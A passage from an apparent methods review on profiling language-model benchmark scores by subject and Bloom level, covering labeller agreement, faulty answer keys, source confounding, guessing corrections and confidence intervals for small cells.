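Aydin and colleagues compared each model's labels with the experts' majority vote. Kappa was 0.424 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.415 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.266 for Llama 3.3 70B, all higher than the 0.117 among the experts themselves. A majority vote evens out some of each expert's peculiarities, so the models can agree with it more than the experts agree with each other without being better judges.

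Moderate agreement can still produce a very different profile. The experts' vote put no questions at Apply, whereas Gemini put 36 there and Llama put 53. A profile based on Llama's labels would therefore have a large Apply cell that does not exist in the experts' version. (The Llama results contain a mistake somewhere, because the published counts allow at most 27 matching labels, and so a kappa of at most 0.24.)

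Models match the existing labels better when teachers have labelled the questions for their own courses. In *Cross-Dataset Bloom Question Classification*, Faraji, Molavi and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 on 4,179 questions from five collections, one of which a language model had written. They measured the match with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the labeller puts questions at a level where they don't belong or misses questions that do belong there. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-5 scored 0.71 to 0.76. This is close to the result in *Automated Analysis of Learning Outcomes and Exam Questions Based on Bloom's Taxonomy* by Kumar, Gulwani and Singh (2025), where the best models from OpenAI and Google labelled 72% to 73% of 600 sentences correctly. When Faraji and colleagues added examples and typical verbs that two experienced teachers had chosen for each collection,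 GPT-5's scores rose to between 0.76 and 0.84.

They also trained smaller programs on one collection at a time. The better one, based on a language model called BERT, scored 0.76 to 0.91 on new questions from the collection it had trained on, but an average of 0.28 less on the other collections. It had apparently learned one group's labelling habits along with the taxonomy. Anyone building a profile has labelling habits too, so it helps to write them down as worked examples, give these to the model, and publish them with the labels.

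Checking one model against another is cheaper than using experts, but it is weaker evidence. *How Do I ...?* (2026) had models and people sort students' questions to a chatbot by type. On the same questions, Fleiss' kappa was 0.532 among the models and 0.472 among the people, but the labels the models agreed on often differed from the people's. Models that learned from similar text may share the same mistakes. They do not always agree, either: in *LearnOpt* (2026), two small models gave the same tag to 50 of 74 exam questions, for a kappa of 0.51. (Those tags were not Bloom levels.)

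Wang and colleagues had three models judge the quality of newly generated questions, and discarded cases with low agreement. Similarly filtering a benchmark profile to keep only the questions whose labels several models agree on would remove the borderline questions, and the cells would no longer add up to the total score.

### Agreement on the ADeLe scales

ADeLe's labellers rate demands rather than choose a single level, so its researchers measured agreement with rWG. To provide a human comparison, a panel of experts made 900 ratings, an average of 50 per scale, and reached a consensus through the Delphi method, in which participants revise their judgements over several rounds. The supplement to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* reports an average rWG with this consensus of 0.86 for GPT-4o, 0.83 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.74 for Llama-3.1-8B, a much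 smaller model. (The 18 values printed for Llama average 0.77.) Agreement varied by scale. For knowledge of natural science, DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.96 and Llama 0.88, but for formal science they reached 0.67 and 0.54.

These figures can't be compared with the kappas for Bloom levels. On the usual definition, an average rWG of 0.86 could mean that GPT-4o matched the experts exactly on 80% of the questions and was two levels off on the rest, or that it matched them on only 18% and was one level off on the rest. An error of one level does less harm on a demand scale than in a Bloom grid, because it moves the question one step along a curve instead of putting it in a cell for a different kind of thinking. But large errors do occur. For knowledge of applied science, the experts gave a question about the results of fertilization a 0, and GPT-4o gave it a 4.

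The supplement describes two other checks. When the researchers reshuffled the answer options of 200 multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o's new ratings agreed with its old ones at 0.92 on average, but only at 0.74 for everyday knowledge. The order of the options should not affect what a question demands, so differences between the old and new ratings are labelling noise. The researchers also tested how well each labeller's ratings predicted whether models would answer correctly. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, GPT-4o's ratings scored 0.838, DeepSeek-V3's 0.835 and Llama's 0.803. Changing the labeller therefore made little difference to the predictions, but this does not show that each scale measures the ability it is named after.

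GPT-4o was both the labeller and one of the models tested, so if it misread a question, it might both rate and answer it wrongly. The researchers found little sign of this overall. The correlation between GPT-4o's disagreements with the experts and its wrong answers averaged −0.06, though it ranged from −0.35 to 0.38 on individual scales.

### What labelling errors do to the scores

Labelling errors leave the total score unchanged, because they only move questions between cells. Their effect on the cells depends on which questions move.

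Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% on Apply questions and 50% on Analyze questions, the two groups are equal in size, and the labeller mislabels 20% of the questions in each group as belonging to the other.

- Measured accuracy at Apply is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%.
- Measured accuracy at Analyze is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 70% = 54%.

The gap shrinks from 20 points to 12. In general, if the two groups are the same size and the labeller puts a share e of each into the other, the measured gap is the true gap times (1 − 2e). At e = 0.5 the labels are random and the gap disappears. If a blind check shows that e is 0.2, dividing the measured 12 points by 0.6 gives the original 20, but it also magnifies any random error in the 12.

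This calculation assumes that the swapped questions are typical of their true level. They may not be, since a labeller can mistake difficulty for level. Suppose each group has 100 questions and the labeller moves 20 hard Apply questions, on which the model scores 40%, to Analyze. The labeller also moves 20 easy Analyze questions, on which the model scores 80%, to Apply. The Apply cell loses 8 correct answers and gains 16, so its accuracy rises from 70% to 78%. The Analyze cell falls from 50% to 42%. The gap is now 36 points, nearly twice its true size, although the labeller made the same number of mistakes as before. Labelling errors can therefore exaggerate differences as well as hide them.

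In a small cell, wrongly added questions can outnumber the correctly labelled ones, as in the earlier Create example, and distort the score. Suppose that 100 questions in a pool of 2,000 truly belong to Evaluate. The labeller finds 80 of them and wrongly adds 5% of the other 1,900, which is 95 questions, so 54% of the 175 questions in the cell do not belong there. If the model's true accuracy is 40% on Evaluate questions and 70% on the rest, the cell will show 56%, making the model's weakness on Evaluate questions look much smaller than it is.

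It is more useful to report, for each level, the share of questions labelled with that level that a blind check also places there than to report a single agreement figure for the whole pool. The single figure would look reassuring in this example because the labeller was right about whether a question belongs to Evaluate in 94% of cases. For a cell of 175 questions, experts could relabel all of them.

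### What the level says about the model's own thinking

Even a correct label describes what a person would have to do to answer the question, which depends on what that person already knows. STEMVerse labels a question about the electric and magnetic potentials of a moving charge as Remember. A physicist who knows the formulas can recall them, but one who has forgotten them would need a long derivation. Similarly, an Analyze question becomes a Remember question for a model that saw the answer in training, so a high score at Analyze may partly reflect memory.

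Researchers can investigate this by looking at reasoning traces, the text that some models write while working towards an answer. Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2026), in *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy*, collected traces from seven models on 3,138 mathematics problems, from school word problems to competition questions. Another model, Llama-3.3-70B, divided each trace into steps and gave each step a Bloom level. Two people independently labelled 1,633 of these steps. Their agreement (kappa) with Llama was 0.92 and 0.91, and their agreement with each other was 0.89.

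Agreement was probably much higher than for exam questions because a step shows what the model is doing. "Let me double-check my calculations" is easy to label as Evaluate, whereas labelling a question means imagining how someone would solve it. The two labellers had also prepared together, since one was an author of the study and the authors had trained the other.

Across all the models' traces, 34% of the steps were at Apply, 21% at Understand, 19% at Evaluate and 13% at Analyze. On the same problems, Evaluate accounted for 26% of the steps from Qwen3-30B, which often checked its work, but 9% of those from a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. If models can reach an answer in such different ways, one label per question cannot describe them all.

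The type of problem made a difference, roughly as expected. Analyze steps stayed common for longer on competition problems than on school problems. In a separate test of judging whether arguments were logically valid, the models analyzed and interpreted more and carried out procedures less. These results give some support to the idea that different questions call for different kinds of thinking, even if no question calls for only one kind.

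The results also depend on which text the researchers label. In the final written solutions, Remember and Apply together made up 73% of the steps, and Evaluate fell from 19% to 5%. Someone who read only those solutions would conclude that the models rarely check their work.

Zoumpoulidi and colleagues did not label the questions, so their study cannot show how often a model recalls the answer to a question labelled Analyze. The share of steps they coded as Remember does not show this either, because that category includes repeating a number from the problem as well as recalling a theorem. Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model, had by far the highest share of Remember steps, at 28%, partly because it kept restating its final answer. A more direct test would label the questions blind, code the traces for the same questions, and look for Analyze questions that a model answers without any Analyze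 steps. This test would still miss cases where a model had memorised the answer but wrote out an analysis anyway.

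## Separating subject and level from everything else that differs between questions

Even if every label is right, two cells usually differ in more than subject or cognitive level. The questions in one cell may come from a harder source, have more answer options, or have more mistakes in their answer keys. They may also be newer, so the model is less likely to have seen them in training.

### How pooling can reverse a comparison

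Suppose a pool combines two benchmarks, X and Y, and Y is much harder. Within each, a model scores ten points higher on Remember questions than on Analyze questions, but most of the Remember questions come from Y and most of the Analyze questions come from X.

| | Source X | Source Y | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | 14 of 20 (70%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 38 of 100 (38%) |
| Analyze | 48 of 80 (60%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 52 of 100 (52%) |

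Analyze is 14 points ahead in the pooled scores, although the model is worse at Analyze in each benchmark. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox and usually illustrate it with medical examples. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025), which tests whether language models avoid common statistical mistakes, uses data in which a drug seems to help patients overall but harms them in every age group.

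A full reversal requires a lopsided mix like this one, but pooling can also create or hide a difference without a reversal. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) examined measures of a model's internal activity across several African languages. One measure had a correlation of 0.296 with the outcome the researchers wanted to predict, but only 0.061 once they controlled for language. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026), after models were trained to be fairer on one attribute, their scores on ambiguous questions dropped for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. The harm was not apparent until the researchers separated ambiguous questions from clear ones.

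To check whether differences between subjects or levels could reflect differences between sources, evaluators can count the questions from each source in every cell before looking at any scores. In STEMVerse, Li and colleagues took physics, chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, GPQA and SuperGPQA, among other sources, and physics also includes a set of physical-commonsense questions. Their mathematics questions come from six other sources, such as GSM8K and the AIME competition, none of which supplies questions in the other subjects. One can therefore compare physics with biology on the sources they share, but a gap between mathematics and physics could come entirely from the choice of benchmarks.

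### Answer options and guessing

A model that knows nothing will get about 25% on questions with four options and 10% on questions with ten. To remove this advantage, suppose that the model knows the answer to a share q of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. With k options, its expected accuracy is

p = q + (1 − q) / k

Solving for q gives the correction for guessing:

q = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

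Corrected for guessing, an accuracy of 40% on four-option questions becomes (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 20%. On ten-option questions, the same accuracy becomes (0.40 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 33%. Two cells with equal raw accuracy can therefore differ by 13 points after the correction. If a cell contains questions with different numbers of options, the builder should correct each group separately and then combine the results. Questions without options need no correction.

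The formula assumes that the model either knows the answer or picks every option with equal probability. Often neither is true. A model that can rule out two of the four options on every question, and guesses between the other two, will get about 50%, which the formula corrects to 33% even though the model knows none of the answers. Tempting wrong options have the opposite effect and can push the corrected score below zero.

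Models may also favour certain positions in the list of options. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025), a critique of language-model benchmarks, cites a study in which reordering the options changed accuracy by up to 25 percentage points. Averaging each question's results over several option orders reduces this problem but does not account for partial knowledge. Publishing the raw scores next to the corrected ones is therefore useful, as is caution about any difference between cells that appears in only one set of scores.

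### Hard questions and relative weakness

Suppose a model scores 50% on 100 organic chemistry questions and 70% on 100 ecology questions. The organic chemistry questions may be harder, and the easiest way to check is to see how other models do on the same questions. A model is relatively weak in a cell if it falls further below the comparison models there than it does on the whole pool.

| | Organic chemistry | Ecology | Total |
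|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| Model B | 52% | 88% | 70% |

Model A is 10 points behind model B overall, 2 points behind in organic chemistry and 18 points behind in ecology. Ecology is A's weakness relative to B, even though A scores higher in ecology than in organic chemistry. A developer who looked only at A's scores would probably have collected more chemistry questions for training.

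Model A's relative weakness depends on the model it is compared with. Suppose model C scores 80% in organic chemistry and 72% in ecology, or 76% overall. Model A is 16 points behind C overall, 30 points behind in organic chemistry and 2 points behind in ecology, so its relative weakness is now organic chemistry. Both results are correct, but neither means much unless the profile names the comparison model. Comparing with the average of a varied group of models gives steadier results than comparing with any single model. The average should exclude the model under test, which would otherwise be partly compared with itself.

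Relative weakness is also a poor measure where nearly all models succeed or nearly all fail. If the comparison models all score 98% in a cell, another model can beat them by at most 2 points, and if they all score 5%, it can trail them by at most 5 points.

Another option is to compare questions of similar difficulty. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) tested models on English questions from MMLU-Pro and questions in Indian languages from IndicMMLU-Pro. Average accuracy was 62% on the English questions and 48% on the others. The researchers did not attribute this gap to language, because the two sets might also differ in subjects, difficulty, answer options and translation. They estimated each question's difficulty from the share of the other models that answered it correctly, and also compared the languages within bands of similar difficulty. These bands are approximate, because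 the correlation between any two models' right and wrong answers was only 0.40 to 0.52.

Matching on difficulty can also remove the effect that the profile is meant to show. If Analyze questions are harder because analysis is hard for every model, comparing only equally hard Remember and Analyze questions will remove the score gap between the two levels. This method can therefore show that one model is unusually weak at analysis, but not that models in general are weak at it.

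Ratings of how hard people find the questions are not a good substitute. Fodor notes that language models scored about the same on GPQA's hardest questions as on its easier ones, whereas the gap between human experts and non-experts was much larger on the hardest ones.

### Wrong answer keys

If the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses the point. These mistakes are spread unevenly across subjects, so they matter more for a profile than evenly spread ones would. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 questions in each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions have a fault, such as a wrong key, unclear wording or more than one correct option.

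| MMLU subject | Faulty questions out of 100 | Of these, wrong key |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 57 | 33 |
| Logical fallacies | 26 | 3 |
| College chemistry | 25 | 21 |
| Professional law | 18 | 2 |
| High school chemistry | 1 | 0 |
| College physics | 0 | 0 |

Some of the mistakes arose when the questions were copied from their sources. In college chemistry, for example, part of a long question sometimes became option A, and the original option D disappeared.

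Faulty questions can change a subject's score a lot. College chemistry has exactly 100 questions, so the experts checked all of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 59% on the full set and 73% on the 75 sound questions, so it matched the key on about 55 sound questions and 4 faulty ones. College physics had no faulty questions, so the original keys understated the model's chemistry score relative to its physics score by 14 points. Without the faulty questions, its virology score rose from 60% to 91%, and what had looked like a weak subject became a strong one.

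Faulty questions can also change the order of the models within a subject. Llama 3.1 405B was eighth of ten models on the full virology set, but tied for first on the sound questions. (One of the published results must be a mistake. GPT-4 supposedly fell from 91% to 43% in human sexuality after the removal of faulty questions, but it had not missed enough questions for that to be possible.)

Harder benchmarks have the same problem. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), who organised the benchmark, put the rate of expert disagreement over its answers at 15.4% overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143, and could not settle the other 689.

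The kind of problem varied by subject. Among the questions that failed the first check, Zhai and colleagues judged the answer wrong for 37% in mathematics and 38% in biology and medicine. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they could not decide whether the answer was wrong for about two thirds to three quarters of the questions. An undecided answer may well be wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from the same benchmark and found that 16 had an incorrect or physically impossible answer.

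After the repairs, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on the text-only questions rose from 40% to 48%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 25% to 36%. The order of the seven models in the published results stayed the same, except that one tie was broken. On the repaired questions, scores rose most in physics and in biology and medicine, and less in chemistry and computer science. The faulty questions therefore affected the subject profile more than the ranking. The size of the gains is somewhat uncertain because the reviewers used the models' failures to help decide which questions to re-examine.

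*From Small to Large* (2026) found a similarly stable ranking in medicine. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the answer keys of 612 questions, and a second reviewer tried to defend every key that it rejected. Removing the 125 questions that still looked faulty raised twelve models' scores by two to three points each, and only two models that had been tied changed order. The audit relied on a model, so no doctor has confirmed these faults.

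Faulty answer keys matter more as scores approach 100%. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a leaderboard for the hardest part of GPQA, the best model had scored 95.45% by September 2026, and the next two were less than a point behind. The best model missed only 9 of the 198 questions. If a few of those have wrong keys, they could account for much of the model's apparent remaining weakness.

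A simple way to find wrong answer keys is to check the questions that almost every model misses. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) did this with 73 multiple-choice questions from statistics exams and found two wrong keys, both in a high school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions. A key is even more suspect when the models agree on the same "wrong" answer. In *From Small to Large*, at least eight of the twelve models chose the same option on 94 of the questions that none of them got right, and the audit rejected the key for 59 of these. Automatic searches without expert review still miss many faulty questions. The warning signs in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) caught between two and four of the nine faulty questions that experts had identified in its sample.

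Checking only the questions that models miss finds faults that lower scores but overlooks those that raise them. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, therefore selected for expert review both the 20 questions that the fewest models answered correctly and 20 that all 21 models answered correctly. Estimating how common faults are in each cell also requires a random sample from every cell. The builder can then remove or repair the faulty questions and recalculate the profile. If a question is dropped or only its answer key is wrong, the builder can reuse the original responses without running the models again.

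The script that marks the answers can be wrong too. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) counts this as a separate kind of fault, in which the script marks a correct response wrong because its format differs from the key. This is mostly a risk for written answers, so it can lower the score in a mathematics cell full of formulas without affecting a multiple-choice biology cell.

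### Exposure in training

Once a benchmark is public, its questions and answers can end up in the text that developers use to train models. This is more likely for older and more popular benchmarks. If most Remember questions in a pool come from an old benchmark and most Analyze questions come from a new one, memorisation can produce the same score gap as a weakness in analysis.

Fodor gives an example from SciEval, a science benchmark that includes fixed public questions and newly generated ones. GPT-4 answered 65% of the public physics questions correctly, but only 26% of the new ones. Fodor treats the difference as a sign of how much exposure to the public questions had helped. But generated questions can also be harder or of a different type, which may explain some of the difference. A fair check uses new questions that closely match the old ones, such as the same calculation with different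 numbers.

Faulty questions offer another way to look for memorisation, because a model that gives the same wrong answer as the key has probably seen the key. Gema and colleagues found that in professional law and formal logic, models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones, and suggest that the models may have memorised them. But 11 of the 18 faulty questions in law and 9 of the 13 in logic had more than one correct option, so a model could match the key without having seen it. Questions where the keyed answer is plainly wrong would be a better test, but there were only two in law and one in logic.

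The best remedy is to keep some questions private or to write new ones for each round of testing. If that is too expensive, the builder can at least record when each source was published and calculate a separate profile for questions based on sources published after the model's training data ended.

### Adjusting for the source

Several remedies use existing questions. The simplest is to compare cells only within the same source benchmark. In the example with X and Y, this gives Remember a ten-point advantage in both sources, and the reversal disappears. However, this method requires enough questions of both kinds in the same benchmark, and it discards sources that have only one kind.

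Reweighting keeps all the sources but gives every cell the same mix of them. If X and Y each count for half, the Remember score is (70% + 30%) / 2 = 50%, and the Analyze score is (60% + 20%) / 2 = 40%. Any other common mix would give the same ten-point gap here, because the gap is ten points in both sources. If Remember were ahead in one source and behind in the other, the choice of mix would determine which level scored higher, and showing the sources separately would be more honest. Reweighting also makes some questions count much more than others. The 20 Remember questions from X make up half of the Remember score, so a lucky guess on one of them matters four times as much as a lucky guess on one of the 80 from Y.

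Regression can adjust for several differences at once. A logistic regression predicts whether the model will answer each question correctly:

log(p / (1 − p)) = baseline + source effect + level effect

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, and p / (1 − p) is the odds. In source X, the odds are 70 to 30 for Remember and 60 to 40 for Analyze, and the logarithms of these odds differ by 0.44. In source Y, they differ by 0.54. The regression would estimate a level effect of about 0.5, meaning that the odds of a correct answer are about 1.6 times as high for Remember as for Analyze. The regression can also include terms for subject, number of options or question length. The formula assumes that the effect of level is about the same in every source, unless the builder adds terms that let it vary.

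None of these methods works if each source supplies only one of the labels. If all Remember questions came from Y and all Analyze questions from X, there would be no way to tell the effect of level from the effect of source. *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data* (2026) describes the same problem in biology, where a single study usually covers one condition or a few related ones, with its own equipment and samples. A program trained on many such studies can appear to recognise the condition when it has only learned to recognise the study, and its accuracy looks the same either way. STEMVerse's comparison of mathematics with the other subjects has this problem, and more questions from the same benchmarks would not solve it.

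Comparing questions within one benchmark does not remove every other difference, because benchmarks often combine questions from several sources. MMLU's virology questions mostly come from one textbook, and many of its formal logic questions come from a single website. A regression that treats MMLU as one source would still count errors in the virology answer key as a model's weakness in virology.

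### Testing the same knowledge at several levels

The most direct remedy is to write new questions that test the same knowledge at different levels. *Evaluating LLMs Across Multi-Cognitive Levels* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attempted this in medicine with a benchmark called MultiCogEval. Its three levels loosely follow Bloom's taxonomy and the stages of a doctor's training.

- **Low** is meant to test basic knowledge. It uses 795 five-option questions from MedQA, which come from the American medical licensing exam, and 2,816 four-option questions from MedMCQA, which come from Indian entrance exams.
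- **Middle** is meant to test the application of that knowledge. The team turned each question into six new ones, two of each type, for a total of 21,666. The model has to judge whether a statement is true, check someone else's answer and correct it if necessary, or decide whether the right answer is among the options at all.
- **High** is meant to test problem solving with 2,176 hospital records. The model reads a patient's history, orders examinations and tests, and gives a diagnosis. The records cover 42 diseases that also appear in the exam questions.

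The team tested eight medical models and 32 general ones, which ranged in size from a model with 2 billion parameters to the much larger DeepSeek-V3. The scores below are percentages, corrected for guessing.

| Model | Low, MedQA | Low, MedMCQA | Middle, MedQA | Middle, MedMCQA | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.3 | 64.0 | 57.0 | 41.7 | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.3 | 65.8 | 44.8 | 40.1 | 19.4 |
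| Qwen2.5-72B | 67.8 | 61.8 | 49.5 | 40.6 | 16.1 |
| Llama3-70B | 63.7 | 60.8 | 41.8 | 36.3 | 17.8 |

All four do much worse at each higher level. Because the Low and Middle questions test the same facts, the drop between them can't come from a different choice of topics, which is an advantage over a relabelled pool. But the question format also changes with the level, and much of the drop seems to come from that change.

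More than half of GPT-4o's 22-point drop from Low to Middle comes from one task, deciding whether the right answer is among the options. Without it, the drop would be about 9 points. GPT-4o's corrected score on this task was 22.4%, compared with 58.8% for judging statements and 66.3% for correcting answers. DeepSeek-V3 scored only 6.3%, little better than chance. Some models may have the medical knowledge but tend not to answer that none of the options is right.

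The correction for guessing also affects the comparison. GPT-4o's corrected score of 58.8% on true-or-false statements corresponds to a raw accuracy of 79.4%, slightly higher than its raw 77.8% on the original questions, which were supposedly the simpler task. Zhou and colleagues argue that multiple-choice options give the model additional clues. If so, the correction is too small for those questions, and the Low scores are higher than they should be.

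The High level uses different source material from the other levels, has no answer options, and requires a long exchange instead of a single answer. Its score multiplies each correct diagnosis by the share of the recorded tests that the model ordered. GPT-4o made the right diagnosis 49.2% of the time, and the adjustment for tests reduced this to 19.3%. But the models were instructed to order tests only when necessary, so a model could lose points for following instructions. Because of these differences, the 19.3% is not comparable with the scores at the other levels.

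Four clinicians also answered a sample of 100 questions. Their accuracy fell from 68.8% at the Low level to 54.2% and then 23.5% at the two higher levels, which they also rated as more difficult. Zhou and colleagues take this as support for their levels. The results confirm that the tasks get harder, but they don't show whether that is because of the kind of thinking, the format or the scoring.

Comparisons between models are more convincing because both models answer the same questions. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, beat the related DeepSeek-V3 by 9.8 points at the Low level, 23.1 at the Middle level and 7.1 at the High level. V3 is therefore weakest relative to R1 at the Middle level, and harder questions alone would not explain why the gap is so much wider there. However, R1 might be better at handling the unusual formats rather than at applying medical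 knowledge.

A stricter design would also keep the format the same. One question could be the earlier Remember example about pyruvate and thiamin. The other could describe a patient whose blood pyruvate rises abnormally after a glucose infusion and ask which vitamin is probably lacking, with the same four vitamins as options. Suppose a model answers the recall version correctly for 80 of 100 such pairs, but answers the patient version correctly for only 50 of those 80. By the correction for guessing, about 7 of the 80 correct recall answers were probably lucky, so most of the 30 failures would involve facts that the model could recall but did not apply. For every fact, an expert has to spend time writing the pair and checking that the patient version is not simply a well-known textbook case.

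## Estimating accuracy when a cell holds few questions

A cell can be too small to give a precise estimate of accuracy, even if it has correct labels, sound answer keys and a fair mix of sources. If a model answers 18 of 30 immunology questions correctly, it scores 60%, but its accuracy on similar immunology questions in general could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%.

### These questions or similar ones

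The uncertainty of a score depends on what the score is meant to describe. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, treat a benchmark as a complete, fixed set of questions, so a model's score in a cell has sampling error only if the evaluator ran just some of the cell's questions. For example, running 100 of a cell's 200 questions multiplies the usual standard error by √(1 − 100/200), or about 0.71.

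Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, instead treats the questions as a random sample from an infinite supply of similar ones. The aim is then to estimate how the model would do on that whole supply, which is what most people mean when they call a model weak in immunology. This estimate always carries some uncertainty, even if the model has answered every question in the cell.

Nobody drew the questions at random, so the true uncertainty is larger than any formula shows. Kawano and colleagues demonstrate the problem using chatbot replies that users had rated. They sampled rejected replies at about twice the rate of the others, then calculated averages as if the sample were random. Larger samples did not remove the bias, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

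A claim about a model's knowledge in general needs an even wider interval, because it has to allow for the choice of subjects as well as questions. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) does this for MMLU in one of its checks by drawing subjects at random and keeping all their questions. It also warns that MMLU's 57 subjects are not a random sample of all knowledge.

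### How quickly a grid runs out of questions

STEMVerse has 27 named subfields and six Bloom levels, which makes 162 cells. Its 20,374 questions average about 126 per cell, but they are spread unevenly. Biology has only 1,652 questions for eight subfields, an average of 34 per cell. Li and colleagues report that Analyze and Apply are the largest levels in every discipline. If those two levels held 80% of the biology questions, the 32 biology cells at the other four levels would average about ten questions each.

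Some benchmarks have too few questions per cell even when split along a single axis. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had about 300 problems in 23 categories when *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) described it, and some categories had fewer than three problems.

### Standard errors and Wilson intervals

The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary from one random set of questions to another. For a cell with n questions and accuracy p, it is

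standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With 30 questions and an accuracy of 60%, the standard error is 8.9 percentage points. The usual 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Miller recommends this method, but he has large benchmarks in mind and suggests that new ones should have at least 1,000 questions. The method relies on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent measurements approximately follow a bell curve.

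The approximation is unreliable in small cells. If a model answers all ten questions in a cell correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, even though ten questions are too few to establish perfect accuracy. If it answers nine correctly, the interval runs from 71% to 109%.

Bowyer and colleagues show that the problem also occurs in less extreme cases. They simulated 80,000 sets of results with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, where they knew the true accuracy, and counted how often each type of interval contained it. The usual 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the existing results, also contained it less than 95% of the time.

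The Wilson interval came much closer to 95%. It contains every true accuracy that would make the observed score unsurprising, and works out the standard error separately for each candidate accuracy instead of using the observed score. For k correct answers out of n, with z = 1.96,

centre = (k + z²/2) / (n + z²)

margin = z / (n + z²) × √(k × (n − k) / n + z²/4)

Since z² is nearly 4, the centre is roughly the accuracy the model would have if it had answered four more questions and got two of them right.

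| Questions | Correct | Usual 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval | Wilson width (points) | Lower Wilson limit if all are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 13% to 120% | 21% to 94% | 73 | 44% |
| 10 | 6 | 30% to 90% | 31% to 83% | 52 | 72% |
| 30 | 18 | 42% to 78% | 42% to 75% | 33 | 89% |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 70% | 50% to 69% | 19 | 96% |
| 400 | 240 | 55% to 65% | 55% to 65% | 10 | 99% |

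Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval that initially treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely. In most cells it is nearly identical to the Wilson interval. They chose not to set a minimum cell size for using the usual formula, because the better methods are just as easy to use and no worse in large cells. Miller's method and theirs give almost the same answer for a whole benchmark, so the disagreement matters mainly when a benchmark is split into cells.

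The minimum size of a cell depends on how precise its score has to be. For a 95% margin of error of m, a cell needs about 3.84 × p × (1 − p) / m² questions, where p is the expected accuracy and both p and m are proportions. At an accuracy of 60%, a margin of 10 points requires 92 questions, and a margin of 5 points requires 369. Comparing two cells requires more questions, because both scores are uncertain. With 30 questions in each cell and accuracies near 60%, the difference has a margin of about 25 points.

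*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives a rule of thumb of at least 20 to 30 results per group for conventional methods, such as the t-test for comparing two averages. The paper recommends its own method, which uses information from other groups, for smaller groups too. If a cell's accuracy is estimated from its own results alone, about 100 is a more sensible minimum. In a cell with fewer than 30, it is probably best to print the counts, such as "6 of 10", because "60%" looks more precise than it is.

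### Comparing two models on the same questions

When two models have answered the same questions, comparing their answers question by question gives a more precise estimate of the difference in accuracy than comparing their separate intervals. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, and the paired comparison cancels out this shared difficulty.

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
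|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 13 | 8 |
| Model A wrong | 2 | 7 |

Model A gets 21 of 30 questions right and model B gets 15, a difference of 20 points. Treating the scores as independent means combining their standard errors as √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which gives a 95% margin of error of 24 points. The paired method records +1 for each question that only A got right, −1 for each that only B got right and 0 for the rest, then calculates the standard error of the mean of those 30 numbers. The margin falls to just under 20 points, so the interval narrowly excludes zero.

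However, this interval still uses the bell-curve approximation. The exact version of McNemar's test avoids it by using only the ten questions on which the models differ. If the models were equally good, each of those questions would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would occur 11% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that A is better. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that paired intervals based on the approximation were unreliable in small samples too, and they recommend a Bayesian version.

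With fewer than six disagreements, the exact test cannot reach the conventional 5% threshold, even if all of them favour the same model. In *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026), models had to recognise that 15 database queries were correct. DeepSeek's reasoning model accepted all 15, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted ten. The models therefore differed on a third of the questions, always in DeepSeek's favour, but five disagreements in one direction give a p-value of 6.25%, which is above the threshold.

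### Shared passages and repeated runs

The formulas so far assume that every question gives independent information. Ten questions about one passage do not, because a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Neither do ten versions of one calculation with different numbers. If each passage or template has m questions, and results within a group have a correlation of r, the variance of the score grows by a factor of

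1 + (m − 1) × r

If a cell has 30 questions, five from each of six templates, and the correlation within a template is 0.5, the factor is 3, so the cell is only as informative as one with ten independent questions.

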